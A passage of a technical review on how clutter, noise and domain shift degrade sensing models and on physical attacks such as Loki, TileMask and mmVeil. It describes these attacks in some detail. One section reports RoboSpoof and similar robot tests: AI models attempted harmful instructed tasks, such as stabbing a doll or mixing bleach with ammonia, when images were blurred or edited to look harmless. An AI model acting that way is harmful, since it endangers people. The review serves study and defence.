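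Assigning each whole recording to either training or testing prevents this leak, and Zhang and colleagues did so in their main test. But both sets still had recordings from the same rooms. The loss of two to four percentage points appeared only when they held out an entire room.

### Holding out whole rooms

To measure how well a model performs in a new room, researchers have to exclude all recordings from that room, even unlabelled ones, from pretraining, training and choosing settings. If they have only a few rooms, they can hold out each one in turn. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) does this with three environments, and keeps related recordings together when it splits the data within each environment.

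Studies should also report results for room changes separately. Wang, Wang and Zhang's 82.0% is an average over five kinds of change, so it could hide a large loss in new rooms if the other losses were small. Averages can also hide unlucky training runs. Platte and colleagues trained each configuration many times, and one clearly passed a test based on its average score even though its worst runs scored far below chance. They recommend judging a system by the score that 95% of its runs exceed.

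The number of rooms matters more than the number of recordings when testing whether a detector will work in new homes. BeamLens has about 500,000 pairs of heatmaps, but they come from only three places. A detector that fails in 60% of homes still has a 6% chance (0.4³) of working in three homes picked at random, so three successes are only weak evidence. To have a 95% chance of catching a detector that fails in one home in 20, researchers would need to test it in 59 homes. Both calculations assume a random sample of homes, which laboratories and corridors do not provide.

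*PINsight* (2026), which examines whether Wi-Fi signals reveal the PINs people type, points out that a method may succeed in another room because it is strong or because the room is much like the first. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by changing one thing at a time, as Tanaka and colleagues did when they moved only the furniture and kept the same room and radar. For a system that adapts to its surroundings, the most informative test would be to let it learn the room, rearrange the furniture again, and check how well it works without new examples.

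## How clutter and noise degrade cameras, microphones, vibration sensors and wearables

A sofa adds reflections to a Wi-Fi receiver's signal, but it blocks a camera's view of whatever is behind it. If a man falls behind the sofa, the image shows the sofa where his body would have been, and no processing can recover the hidden pixels. A microphone is more like the Wi-Fi receiver, because it records the sum of all the sounds that reach it. A wristband hardly measures the room, but its readings depend on who wears it and how tight the strap is.

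Occlusion, in which one object hides another, is the most obvious problem for cameras. An unusual viewing angle can impair recognition nearly as much. If a person 1.7 metres tall lies at 10 degrees to the line of sight of a camera near the floor, their body spans no more of the image than a 30-centimetre object facing the camera. Backgrounds can also mislead a model, for example one that has learned to associate chairs with dining rooms, and an object in one part of an image can change how a model labels another part.

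### ObjectNet: ordinary objects in unusual poses

Most large image collections come from photographs people chose to share online, so they tend to show objects upright, from the front and in their usual places. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a test set without these biases, by paying 5,982 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the phone's screen showed how to hold the object, since an example object might have influenced which one people chose.

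The team collected 95,824 images and kept 50,000, which cover 313 kinds of object. Many of the rejected images were photographs of a screen, taken by people who didn't have the object.

Six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2018 performed 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, the collection used to train them. The comparison covered the 113 kinds of object that appear in both collections. Newer networks did better on both, but the gap remained large. Further training on ObjectNet images helped only slightly.

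ObjectNet is not mainly a test of clutter. Barbu and colleagues note that its objects are usually near the centre of the image and rarely covered by other things, and that many backgrounds are fairly tidy. The networks therefore failed in conditions that were in some ways easier than a real living room, where a camera faces unusual angles and clutter together.

### How an elephant makes a cup disappear

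Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how an unexpected object in a scene affects an object detector. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at different positions in a picture of a living room, and ran the detector on each result. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it reported a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books, and relabelled a chair as a couch, in some cases without the elephant touching them.

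To measure the effect, the researchers slid pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position they matched the detector's boxes for the original objects with its boxes before the pasting, and calculated

S = (sum of the overlaps between matched boxes) / max(|D| − 1, |D₀|)

D₀ is the set of detections in the original image and D is the set after pasting. Subtracting 1 accounts for the pasted object. If the original image has five detected objects and one disappears while the other four stay the same, S is 4/5, or 0.8.

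The table gives the percentage of positions at which S fell below a chosen threshold.

| Threshold for S | All positions | Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | Pasted object covers no other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.6 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 53.7 | 22.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 75.6 | 51.3 | 22.4 |

Occlusion accounts for much of the effect, but some of it remains when the pasted object covers nothing. The right threshold is debatable. At 0.5, losing one object in five doesn't count as a failure, even if that object is a person on the floor, but at 0.99, a box that shifts by a few pixels can.

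Clutter causes detection errors partly because a detector classifies an object using features from a whole rectangle around it, and each feature also depends on pixels outside the rectangle. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this with a partly hidden cat that a detector labelled "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the rectangle didn't change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the rectangle that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the rectangle then changed it to "dog".

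A detector's final clean-up step can spread the effect of a pasted object to other detections. Detectors usually produce several overlapping boxes, keep the one with the highest score and delete its neighbours. If a pasted object lowers the score of the best box, the detector may keep a box it would otherwise have deleted, and then delete others that overlap it.

The cut-out objects had unnaturally sharp edges, which may have contributed to the errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues didn't photograph real objects in the same positions, so the percentages don't show how often a real object in a room would have this effect. But they found harmful positions by trying one after another, without using gradients to search for them as an attacker would.

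### Newer models and unfamiliar angles

Recent detectors can look for anything a user describes in words, but they still miss some objects. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to paint objects into photographs of roads. Misses depended more on where an object was than on what it was. Even when the generator always painted a robot, the misses clustered in particular parts of the image. Detectors can also miss unusual versions of familiar things. *DASH* (2025) shows examples of a detector failing to recognize plush mice and coloured eggs.

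Many vision-language models still have difficulty with changes of angle. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open-source models were right 84.2% of the time when judging whether an object had rotated, but only 37.1% of the time when judging whether the rotation passed 90 degrees. On the second task, guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 93.3%. Proprietary models did better but had the same strengths and weaknesses.

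Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could identify a scene, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Across four versions of Qwen2.5-VL, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 30% to 75% when the angle stayed the same but fell from 29% to 20% when it changed. None of the 14 models with downloadable weights scored above 31% from a new angle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% in its best result and 15% in its worst.

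The strongest models are further ahead on other visual tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested models on 24 kinds of puzzle, including counting points, completing jigsaws and working out how shapes fold. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 92.6% on the standard puzzles to 80.6% on puzzles from a different distribution, Gemini 4 Argon's from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 71.3% to 48.7%. The models had no special training on either set, so part of the drop may be because the second set is harder. The puzzles also contain less clutter than a furnished room.

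A change in camera angle harms some kinds of judgement more than others. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well models could use pictures of a task to estimate how far it had progressed. When the reference pictures came from a different angle, GPT-5's error rose from 14.6 to 20.5, but it ordered the stages just as well. Smaller models' performance fell much more. A home monitor that needs only the sequence "standing, falling, lying" might therefore be less affected by a moved camera than one that needs exact positions.

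### Blurred cameras and dangerous instructions

When a model controls a robot, a recognition error can cause a harmful movement. In November 2026, the company Robocurve published RoboSpoof, a test of five models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. According to *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), each model controlled a real two-armed robot using images from three cameras. After every action, the model received new images and chose what to do next.

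The researchers gave the models five instructions they should have refused: stab an object that turned out to be a baby doll, lower a power socket into water, pour water into a toaster, mix bleach with ammonia, and serve someone a drink from a bottle labelled bleach. The containers were empty and the socket had no power.

The models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials (27%) with clear images, and in 263 (about 88%) when the researchers blurred all the images. In a third condition, the researchers edited the images to make the scene appear harmless, for instance by replacing the doll with an apple and the bleach label with an ordinary drink label. The models then attempted the task in 291 of 300 trials (97%).

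Gemini 4 Argon attempted the task least often, in 45% of blurred trials and 85% of edited ones. If the five models had equal numbers of trials, the other four must have attempted the task in all 240 of their edited trials.

These percentages measure unsafe actions, not just recognition. In the edited trials, a model with perfect recognition would still have tried to stab what appeared to be an apple. The blurred trials are more troubling because the blur was evidence that something was wrong. The model couldn't identify the object in front of the knife, but it could have stopped or requested a clearer image. Blur tests both whether a model recognizes a danger and how it acts when it can't.

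Better recognition would not be enough, because models also attempted harmful tasks when the images were clear in RoboHarm, an earlier Robocurve test. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 attempted the harmful task in 158 of 160 trials across four tasks, which included putting a screwdriver in a toaster and a power bank in water. In the fifth task, Fable refused all 20 requests to stab a doll. The low rate of 27% in RoboSpoof's clear trials therefore does not show how cautious these models are in general, since the rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks and models.

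RoboSpoof also has limits as a test of accidents, and its rates are not probabilities of injury. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) points out that the researchers altered the images and gave the dangerous instructions themselves, so no robot began a harmful task on its own. Software blurred every frame from all three cameras, whereas dirt might cover only part of one lens. Another AI model judged whether each trial counted as an attempt, and nobody checked where the objects ended up.

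A model's judgement can also get worse when it has to work out a situation from images, even if they aren't blurred. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same everyday scenarios as written descriptions and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written version, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the results don't estimate everyday risk, but they show that a written safety test can miss errors caused by misperception.

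Robocurve's researchers recommend safeguards that stop a robot when it lacks information, even if the user tells it to continue. Software can detect a badly blurred image fairly easily, but the same check can't detect a sharp image of the wrong object. These safeguards therefore work better against dirty lenses and poor light than against deliberately edited images.

### A quiet day and a noisy day

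Microphones and vibration sensors rarely lose a signal as completely as a camera does when a sofa blocks its view, but other sources can drown it out. In open air, a sound's energy falls with the square of the distance. If a car 40 metres from a microphone and a generator 10 metres away are equally loud at the source, the microphone receives 16 times as much energy from the generator. Ground vibrations also change with the surface, so the same car produces different signals on gravel and on asphalt.

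*On the Efficiency and Robustness of Vibration-based Foundation Models for IoT Sensing* (Kimura, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such noise at an outdoor research site. Four vehicles (an off-road vehicle, an ordinary car and two ground robots) took turns driving past four sensor units, each with microphones and a geophone, which measures ground vibration. A model had to identify the vehicle from two seconds of sound and vibration.

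Only the operators were there on the first day. On the second day, five or six other research groups worked nearby, people walked and talked near the sensors, generators ran, and a strong wind blew. The sensors and vehicles were the same on both days, so the experiment comes close to isolating a change in background noise.

Kimura and colleagues compared conventional training with FOCAL, a method that first trains a network on unlabelled recordings from other places. FOCAL alters each recording slightly, for instance by stretching it in time, and trains the network to represent both versions similarly. It also separates information shared by sound and vibration from information found in only one of them. The researchers then froze the network and trained a final layer on labelled recordings from the quiet day.

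They did this with two network designs, DeepSense and the Swin Transformer. The table gives percent accuracy on the quiet day, then the noisy day, for three amounts of labelled data.

| Network and training | All labels: quiet / noisy | 10% of labels: quiet / noisy | 1% of labels: quiet / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSense, conventional | 96.8 / 67.7 | 80.8 / 58.1 | 52.5 / 46.9 |
| DeepSense, pretrained | 93.3 / 65.6 | 89.8 / 65.8 | 80.8 / 61.0 |
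| Swin, conventional | 98.4 / 54.5 | 74.3 / 41.8 | 36.6 / 28.4 |
| Swin, pretrained | 95.3 / 66.4 | 94.3 / 69.2 | 83.1 / 55.5 |

On the quiet day, the pretrained DeepSense was as accurate with 1% of the labels as the conventional one was with 10%.

The evidence that pretraining protects against noise is weaker. With all the labels, both pretrained networks lost about 28 percentage points of accuracy on the noisy day. The conventional DeepSense lost 29 and remained slightly more accurate than its pretrained counterpart. Only the Swin Transformer clearly benefited from pretraining at every amount of labelled data, perhaps because its conventional version had fitted the quiet day's data so closely.

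Experience of other places explains only part of the benefit. Kimura and colleagues also trained networks on labelled recordings from the earlier collection, then retrained only the final layer, as with FOCAL, using all the quiet-day labels. On the noisy day, DeepSense reached only 57.7% and Swin 41.8%. Learning without labels seems to have produced more reusable descriptions, although the two kinds of earlier training used different parts of the collection.

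This case study is small, with 23 runs of about ten minutes at one site. Kimura and colleagues acknowledge that they used far less data than a true foundation model would, so more data might give more protection. The quiet-day scores may also be too high, because the training and test samples came from the same day and neighbouring samples overlapped.

### The same movement on another body

Worn sensors avoid most of the clutter in a room, but they have their own sources of domain shift. An accelerometer measures gravity as well as movement. If a level wristband rotates 30 degrees around the arm, all the values on an axis that previously recorded no gravity shift by about 4.9 m/s², half the strength of gravity, even though the person's movement has not changed.

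Software can avoid this problem by using only the total acceleration, √(x² + y² + z²), which stays the same however the device is turned. But the total is also the same whether a person is standing still or lying still. A fall detector that used only the total would lose the change in direction that helps distinguish someone on the floor from someone who has stopped walking.

Moving the sensor to another part of the body is harder to correct for. An ankle swings with each step, while the wrist of someone pushing a walking frame barely moves, so no rotation can turn one signal into the other. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's ankle model mislabelled most chest recordings even without an attack.

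A new device can change the data even when the wearer and position stay the same. A window of 128 measurements lasts 2.56 seconds at 50 measurements a second, but 1.28 seconds at 100. Unless software converts the rate, walking recorded at 100 measurements a second looks half as fast to a model trained at 50. Accelerometers also differ in their maximum reading. A hard fall and a firm sit-down may produce the same peak on a device that stops at twice the strength of gravity, but different peaks on one that stops at eight times.

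The wearer can affect a model's performance more than the device does, as Platte and colleagues found when they tested a model that locates smartphones from magnetic readings. The relative effect may differ for accelerometers, but people carry phones differently and walk at different speeds. If the volunteers are similar in age and build, researchers can miss this problem even when they test on people outside the training data.

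### Which remedies carry over

Varied training data help most when engineers can reproduce the change that will occur in use. They can simulate a rotated wristband almost exactly by multiplying each measurement by a rotation matrix. They can't do the same for a camera, because rotating a photograph of a chair doesn't reveal its underside. Tanaka and colleagues found that flipping radar maps also helped little when they rearranged the furniture. Cameras and radar therefore need real recordings, or realistic simulations, of different scenes.

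Pretraining works with any sensor for which unlabelled recordings are plentiful, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will handle unfamiliar conditions. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared pretrained vision networks on objects seen from increasingly unfamiliar angles. DINOv3 was generally the best, but at the most extreme angles it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands. A model that does well on average can still handle some objects badly, and in a particular home one of those objects may be in view all day.

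Local adaptation suits changes that last. Two minutes of data from a new user restored most of FuseFi's lost accuracy, and that person will probably keep using the system. Kimura and colleagues also adapted their networks to the site, but that training was of limited use a day later when the generators started. They did not retrain the networks with labels from the noisy day, which would have shown how much of the lost performance could be recovered. Even if retraining worked, an installer can't collect labels for every kind of weather in advance. Adaptation is even harder for a robot that moves between homes, because it has no single place to adapt to.

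Combining sensors can help without new training data from each room if the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose a microphone and a wristband each miss 10% of falls. If the misses are independent, an alarm triggered by either sensor misses only 1% of falls. If both sensors miss the same falls, the alarm still misses 10%. It also produces the false alarms of both sensors. Requiring both sensors to detect a fall removes many false alarms, but the system then misses 19% of falls if the misses are independent.

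Two sensors may give less protection than expected because the same disturbance can affect both. On the noisy day, the generators disturbed the air and the ground, which degraded both the microphone and geophone readings. In a home, a vacuum cleaner could do the same to a microphone and a floor sensor. It would barely affect a wristband, which is more likely to fail because its owner left it on the charger. Similarly, dirt would seldom cover all three of the robot's camera lenses at once, but a dark room would affect every camera, and adding a fourth would not help.

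## Ordinary objects used as an attack

A sofa can accidentally hide falls from a sensing system, and an attacker could position one to do so deliberately. The attacker would not need a transmitter, because furniture only reflects and blocks waves already in the room. The hard part is choosing the position, which *Loki* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates for systems that locate a phone or another device from Wi-Fi signals. In this attack, someone moves an object already in the room, such as a vase, by no more than 10 centimetres.

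### What moving a vase does to the signal

Han and colleagues first placed a transmitter and a receiver 2 metres apart and measured the signal with a half-metre-wide vase nearby. In one test, they moved the vase between neighbouring Fresnel zones, where its reflection alternately strengthens and weakens the direct signal. In the other, they moved it within half a metre of the receiver, where a small move could block or uncover the direct path. Both moves changed the CSI considerably.

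These measurements show only that an ordinary object can disturb the input. To mislead a model, the attacker needs to place the object where the disturbance moves the predicted location away from the true one. Trying positions one by one would take a long time and attract attention, so Loki searches for a suitable position in a simulation.

### Searching in a digital copy of the room

The attacker first builds a digital model of the room, measuring its geometry by hand or with a laser scanner. The attacker starts with published values for how each material reflects radio waves, then adjusts them to fit CSI recorded in the room.

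A ray tracer then predicts the CSI. It sends out many simulated rays from the transmitter, follows each one as it reflects, scatters or bends around edges, and adds up those that reach the receiver. Since a ray's phase depends on its length, the program can calculate how the CSI would change if the vase moved slightly. It passes this result through the localization model to get the gradient of the location error with respect to the vase's position. The search looks for the position P that maximizes

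L(F(R(P)), Λ) − λU(P), with ‖P − P₀‖ ≤ 10 cm

R is the ray tracer, F is the localization model, Λ is the device's true location and L measures the error. P₀ is the vase's starting position, and U is a penalty that rises as the vase gets too close to a wall or other furniture. This is gradient ascent within a budget, as in PGD, but the attacker controls only the vase's two floor coordinates, while an intruder who edits a Wi-Fi window can control thousands of values.

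A ray that misses the vase counts fully, while one that hits it no longer reaches the receiver by that route. The ray's contribution therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at the vase's edge and is flat everywhere else, so the search has no gradient to follow. Loki replaces the jump with the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(αx)), where x is the distance in centimetres by which the ray passes inside the edge. With α = 1, the contribution is 0.88 when the ray passes 2 centimetres outside the edge, 0.5 at the edge and 0.12 when it passes 2 centimetres inside. The slope gives the search a direction in which to move the vase. *RayLoc* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses differentiable ray tracing for the opposite purpose, to make localization more accurate.

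The digital model of the room is never exact. Han and colleagues put the error of a laser scan at under 2 centimetres. If an object that reflects a wave almost straight back is 2 centimetres out of place in the model, the simulated path length is wrong by about 4 centimetres, or two thirds of a wavelength at 5 GHz. The simulation could then predict that two waves reinforce each other when they actually cancel.

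Loki deals with this by optimizing over many conditions, as attackers do with printed patterns. At each step, it averages over five random variations in geometry, materials and hardware, and adds noise recorded in the real room at different times of day. The material values vary by up to 5%. The size of the geometric variations is less clear, because the paper gives it as a fraction of a wavelength in one place and as up to two wavelengths in another. Two wavelengths would be at least as large as the permitted move.

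### Results in four rooms

The team tested Loki against four localization models in a meeting room, a corridor, a classroom and a laboratory. They define "localization error" as the distance between a model's estimates before and after the move, so their figures measure how far the attack shifted the estimate but not how accurate the models were beforehand. A model that was already off by 1 metre could be off by anything from 2 to 4 metres after a 3-metre shift.

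For every model, the median shift was at least 1.95 metres in the meeting room, 2.15 in the corridor, 3.13 in the classroom and 3.62 in the laboratory. The meeting room measures 3.53 by 2.85 metres, and two random points in it are about 1.7 metres apart on average, so the attack typically moved the estimate there farther than a random guess would have. The attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, with success defined as a shift above a threshold of 1.5 to 2.5 metres, depending on the room.

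Comparing an attack with random movement shows whether it does more damage than ordinary clutter. Han and colleagues placed the object at random within a 20-centimetre range and also tried two search methods that use no gradients. Loki did clearly better than all three, with shifts of up to 4.86 metres. They plot the distributions but don't state an average for random placement, so it is hard to say how much of the damage random placement alone would have caused.

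Allowing the object to move 10 centimetres instead of 5 increased the shift by up to 1.47 metres. Extending the limit to 15 or 20 centimetres added only 0.55 or 0.72 metres. Han and colleagues explain that 10 centimetres is already comparable to the wavelength, so the object can reach both positions where its reflection reinforces other waves and ones where it cancels them.

In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute model, used it to compute a position for the object, and moved the object there in the real room. The table gives the average shift in metres. The figures for a known model come from a separate test, so the comparison is approximate.

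| Target model | Attacker knows the model | Attacker uses a convolutional substitute |
|---|---|---|
| CiFi | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| AAR | 3.65 | 2.51 |
| DLoc | 3.35 | 2.13 |
| SIABR | 3.35 | 1.87 |

The attack had its lowest success rate, 44%, against SIABR, which also contains a recurrent network. Using a substitute model with a similar structure raised SIABR's average shift above 2.5 metres. The attack kept about 60% of its effect without access to the target model, so it transferred much better than the attacks on stored Wi-Fi data in Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's benchmark. One likely reason is that moving an object gives every model a room layout it was not trained on, even if the object's position exploits no weakness of the target.

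There is no direct comparison of the shifts predicted in simulation with those measured in the same rooms. The closest evidence comes from removing the method's allowances for modelling errors one at a time. The median shift was 3.89 metres with all the allowances, 2.25 without the one for hardware, 2.21 without the one for geometry and 1.89 without the one for materials. A position that looks harmful in one exact simulation can therefore lose about half its effect in practice.

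These results are about locating a device and don't show that a vase can prevent a fall from being detected. A localization model relies on steady reflections, which change when an object is moved, but many fall detectors suppress steady reflections and respond to changes instead.

### What the attacker has to know

Loki's attacker needs the room's layout, the positions and orientations of the Wi-Fi devices, and CSI recorded on site. Han and colleagues consider this realistic because many places with indoor location services are open to the public. Building the digital model of the room takes far more work than running the search. Simulating one transmitter-receiver pair takes 0.37 seconds on a high-end graphics card, so a search of 20 steps with five variations each takes about 40 seconds per pair.

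The search also requires the location of the device under attack. If the device moves, the object's position has to work everywhere the device might go. In a tracking test with DLoc, moving one object produced a median error of only 1.2 metres. Moving four objects raised the median error to 4.3 metres, but an attacker who moves four pieces of furniture is more likely to be noticed.

The objects can be large. The smallest in the size comparison had a volume of 0.2 cubic metres, the same as a cube with sides of about 58 centimetres. Larger objects and objects closer to the device had a stronger effect.

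### TileMask: a car hidden by two signs

An attacker who can bring in objects has more freedom, because the objects' shape can be part of the design. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) hid a parked car from a neural network that detects vehicles in radar data. They attached two panels to the back of the car, with a total area of 0.06 square metres, and covered them with pizza advertisements. Radar waves pass through thin paper, so the advertisements didn't interfere with the attack.

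Each panel is a 3D-printed base covered with steel tiles 3 centimetres square. The angle of a tile determines how much of the wave returns to the radar. In the team's model, the strength of the echo is proportional to

exp(−θ²/2σ²)

where θ is the angle between the tile's strongest reflection and the direction of the radar, and σ describes how widely the surface scatters. A tile turned away by σ returns 61% of its maximum, and one turned away by 2σ returns 14%. By choosing the angles, the attacker draws a pattern of strong and weak echoes on the car. Zhu and colleagues optimized the pattern against a detector whose parameters they knew, using simulated views of the car from many positions and in front of many backgrounds.

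They then drove a radar-equipped car toward the target, from 20 metres away to 2 metres, ten times in each of four places. The detector found the target in 95% of frames without the panels and in 7% with them. With the panels, it found the target in 20% of frames within 8 metres and in none beyond that.

Two flat metal boards at random angles, with twice the total area, left the detection rate at 93%. Adding metal did almost nothing until its arrangement matched what the network relied on, much as random noise affects image classifiers less than adversarial perturbations do. The arrangement didn't have to be exact, since the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time with the panels 7 centimetres out of place.

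The same panels hid a different real sedan in 88% of frames. In simulation, they hid an SUV in only 38%, and their success rate against three other detectors ranged from 50% to 72%. Zhu and colleagues also made panels that fit inside a backpack. The detector found the person wearing it in 5% of frames, compared with 89% without the panels.

### mmVeil: raising the radar's threshold

Other radar systems decide whether an echo is an object by comparing it with a threshold instead of using a neural network. *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection* (Akinwale, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents mmVeil, an attack on this signal-processing step that hides an intruder by making the surroundings look noisy.

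The radar first sorts echoes into a grid of cells by distance and speed. A fixed threshold would cause constant false alarms in noisy places and miss weak echoes in quiet ones, so the software calculates a separate threshold for each cell from the cells around it. The method is called constant false alarm rate detection, or CFAR. It skips the nearest cells, because a strong echo spills over into them, and averages a ring of reference cells farther out. The threshold is

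T = N · (P^(−1/N) − 1) · I

where N is the number of reference cells, I is their average intensity, and P is the chance of a false alarm in an empty cell that the operator accepts. Akinwale and colleagues set P to 1 in 100,000. With two cells skipped on each side and two used beyond them, the ring has 56 cells, and the threshold is about 12.8 times their average.

Suppose each of the 56 reference cells has an intensity of 1 and an intruder's echo has an intensity of 60. The threshold is 12.8, so the radar detects the intruder. If a metal reflector with an intensity of 300 appears in one of the reference cells, the average rises to 6.3 and the threshold to 81, so the radar no longer detects the intruder.

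But the reflector itself is now detected, which reveals the attacker. Its reference cells contain little except the intruder, so its threshold is about 26, far below 300. The attacker can solve this by using several reflectors that hide one another. With four others in its reference cells, a reflector's threshold is 286, which is slightly too low to hide it. With five others, the threshold rises to 354 and the reflector is hidden too.

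The reflectors must differ slightly in distance and speed to fall in suitable cells, so Akinwale and colleagues mounted 15 of them in a ring with a 73-centimetre radius and rotated it with a motor. The equipment cost less than $100. The attacker must know the radar's position and settings, and the motor changes speed every 30 centimetres as the intruder approaches.

With the ring on a robot crossing an empty car park, the radar detected nothing moving in 44% of frames. Without the ring, it detected the robot in every frame. The attack hid a person in only 15% of frames, or 39% when the person also wore radar-absorbing foam. The robot still wouldn't get past a simple alarm, because it took about 17 seconds to cover the 5 metres and the radar, recording 40 frames a second, detected something in roughly 370 of 670 frames.

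The attack also depends on the software averaging the reference cells to set its threshold. Five strong cells out of 56 hardly affect the median, and Akinwale and colleagues found that mmVeil had almost no effect when the threshold was based on the median instead. The intruder remains easy to see in the full grid, so they expect that a neural network analysing the whole grid could detect the attack. TileMask's pattern, by contrast, targets what a neural network has learned and may do nothing against a plain threshold.

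### Does clutter get in the attacker's way?

If clutter degrades sensing models, it might also spoil an attacker's calculations. The experiments give a mixed answer:

| Attack | Difference from the planned or default conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loki | Books or backpacks missing or added | Negligible |
| Loki | Chairs or desktop computers missing or added | Median shift about 0.66 m smaller |
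| Loki | A sofa or bookshelf missing or added | Median shift about 1.16 m smaller |
| TileMask | Four real places not used in the design | Car still hidden in 91–96% of frames |
| mmVeil | A narrow corridor instead of a car park | Intruder hidden in 34% of frames instead of 44% |

An unexpected sofa reduces Loki's median shift by about 30% from the 3.89 metres measured in the earlier test. Akinwale and colleagues suspect that reflections from the corridor's walls, floor and ceiling blurred the small differences in distance and speed that mmVeil relies on. TileMask barely depends on the background because its panels are attached to the car, and the radar separates the car's echoes from most others by distance and direction. In eight simulated scenes, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the background influenced the detector only 2% to 7% as much as the car and its panels did.

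The metasurface replay is more fragile because its settings no longer fit once a device or a person moves. But Kortz and colleagues found the panel more robust when it imitated a single object. They moved the panel through 89 positions over 44 centimetres without changing its settings. At every position, its reflection was more like the copied object's than the reflections of different objects were like one another.

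Loki's tests with missing and added furniture are also the best available evidence on how long an object's position stays harmful. If someone brings in a chair after the attacker has scanned the room, the digital copy lacks that chair, just as it would if the attacker had overlooked it. A single change of this kind weakens the attack but does not stop it. However, Han and colleagues did not leave an object in place and measure its effect over days or weeks while people walked past and several things moved. Nobody has yet shown how long a position would remain harmful under those conditions.

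Clutter also gives an attacker objects to use. Loki can't be used in an empty room because the attacker isn't allowed to bring anything in. In the tracking test, four movable objects could do more damage than one.

### Accident or intention?

Suppose a location system fails and an investigator finds that a vase has moved 8 centimetres. The investigator may be able to tell from the CSI when the signal changed, but not why, because a cleaner who pushes the vase to that exact spot produces the same reflections as an attacker who computed it. Unlike a forged signal, the measurement is accurate, so it would pass even a perfect authenticity check.

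Zhang, Keliris and colleagues (2021) use the term "threat discrimination" for deciding whether an anomaly comes from an attack or from something else, such as a physical fault. Operators may be able to ignore a small sensor fault, but an attack on the same sensor might require them to shut down the whole process.

The investigator could build a digital copy of the room, as Loki's attacker does, and calculate how harmful the vase's position is compared with others nearby. An unusually harmful position is evidence of intent, but its strength depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers account for 1 in 1,000 moved vases and always find a very harmful position, and 1 in 100 accidental moves ends in an equally harmful one. Among 100,000 moved vases, there would be 100 attacks and about 1,000 harmful accidents, so only about 9% of the vases in very harmful positions would have been put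 there on purpose.

If other evidence had already raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 10, the same finding would raise it to 92%. The investigator therefore has to look beyond the sensor's data. *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*, which covers floodgate sensors, includes factors such as easy physical access to a sensor and poor maintenance. For a moved vase, useful evidence would include camera footage, a record of who entered the room, and a laser scan of the room on a suspect's computer. It would also be suspicious if the vase kept reappearing in the same harmful spot after staff had moved it away.

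Purpose-built objects are easier to recognize as attacks than ordinary ones. Angled steel tiles behind a pizza advertisement, or a motorized ring of reflectors near a security radar, have no obvious innocent explanation. Investigators need to inspect the object, because the radar data may show only a missing car or a noisy background.

Sometimes the measurement does show that something is physically wrong. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack that uses a roadside mirror to fool lidar, which measures distance from the travel time of laser pulses. If the mirror is 10 metres away and reflects the beam onto a car 6 metres farther along, the lidar reports an object 16 metres away in the direction of the mirror. The pulses are genuine, but nothing behind an opaque mirror should be directly visible, and the echo is dimmer because the light reflects off the mirror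 twice. Software that used these clues removed 96% of the false points in real recordings. The clues can't show whether the reflection is an attack, because a large mirror put up for an innocent reason could produce the same false car.

*A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) recommends checking whether a detected object stays consistent over time and across viewpoints, frequencies and types of sensor. This can expose a false object, such as a car that the lidar reports where a camera shows an empty road. The check can't expose the vase, because it is a real object and every sensor locates it correctly.

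Kortz and colleagues point out that if a metasurface replay matches a genuine event to within the receiver's own noise, no check using only the measurement can detect it. Their laboratory attack achieved such a match more often when the receiver was noisier, and less often when the receiver used more antennas or a wider frequency band. An investigator with recordings from a noisy receiver might therefore be unable to tell whether a person or a metasurface panel produced the signal, unless someone finds the panel.

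## Defences against deliberate perturbations and their limits

Engineers can train a model so that small perturbations seldom change its output, or leave the model unchanged and add software that flags altered inputs. Both approaches have had some success on Wi-Fi recordings, but the guarantees cover only very small changes, and the tests did not include moved furniture.

### Adversarial training

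Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the recorded examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low average loss after an attack:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

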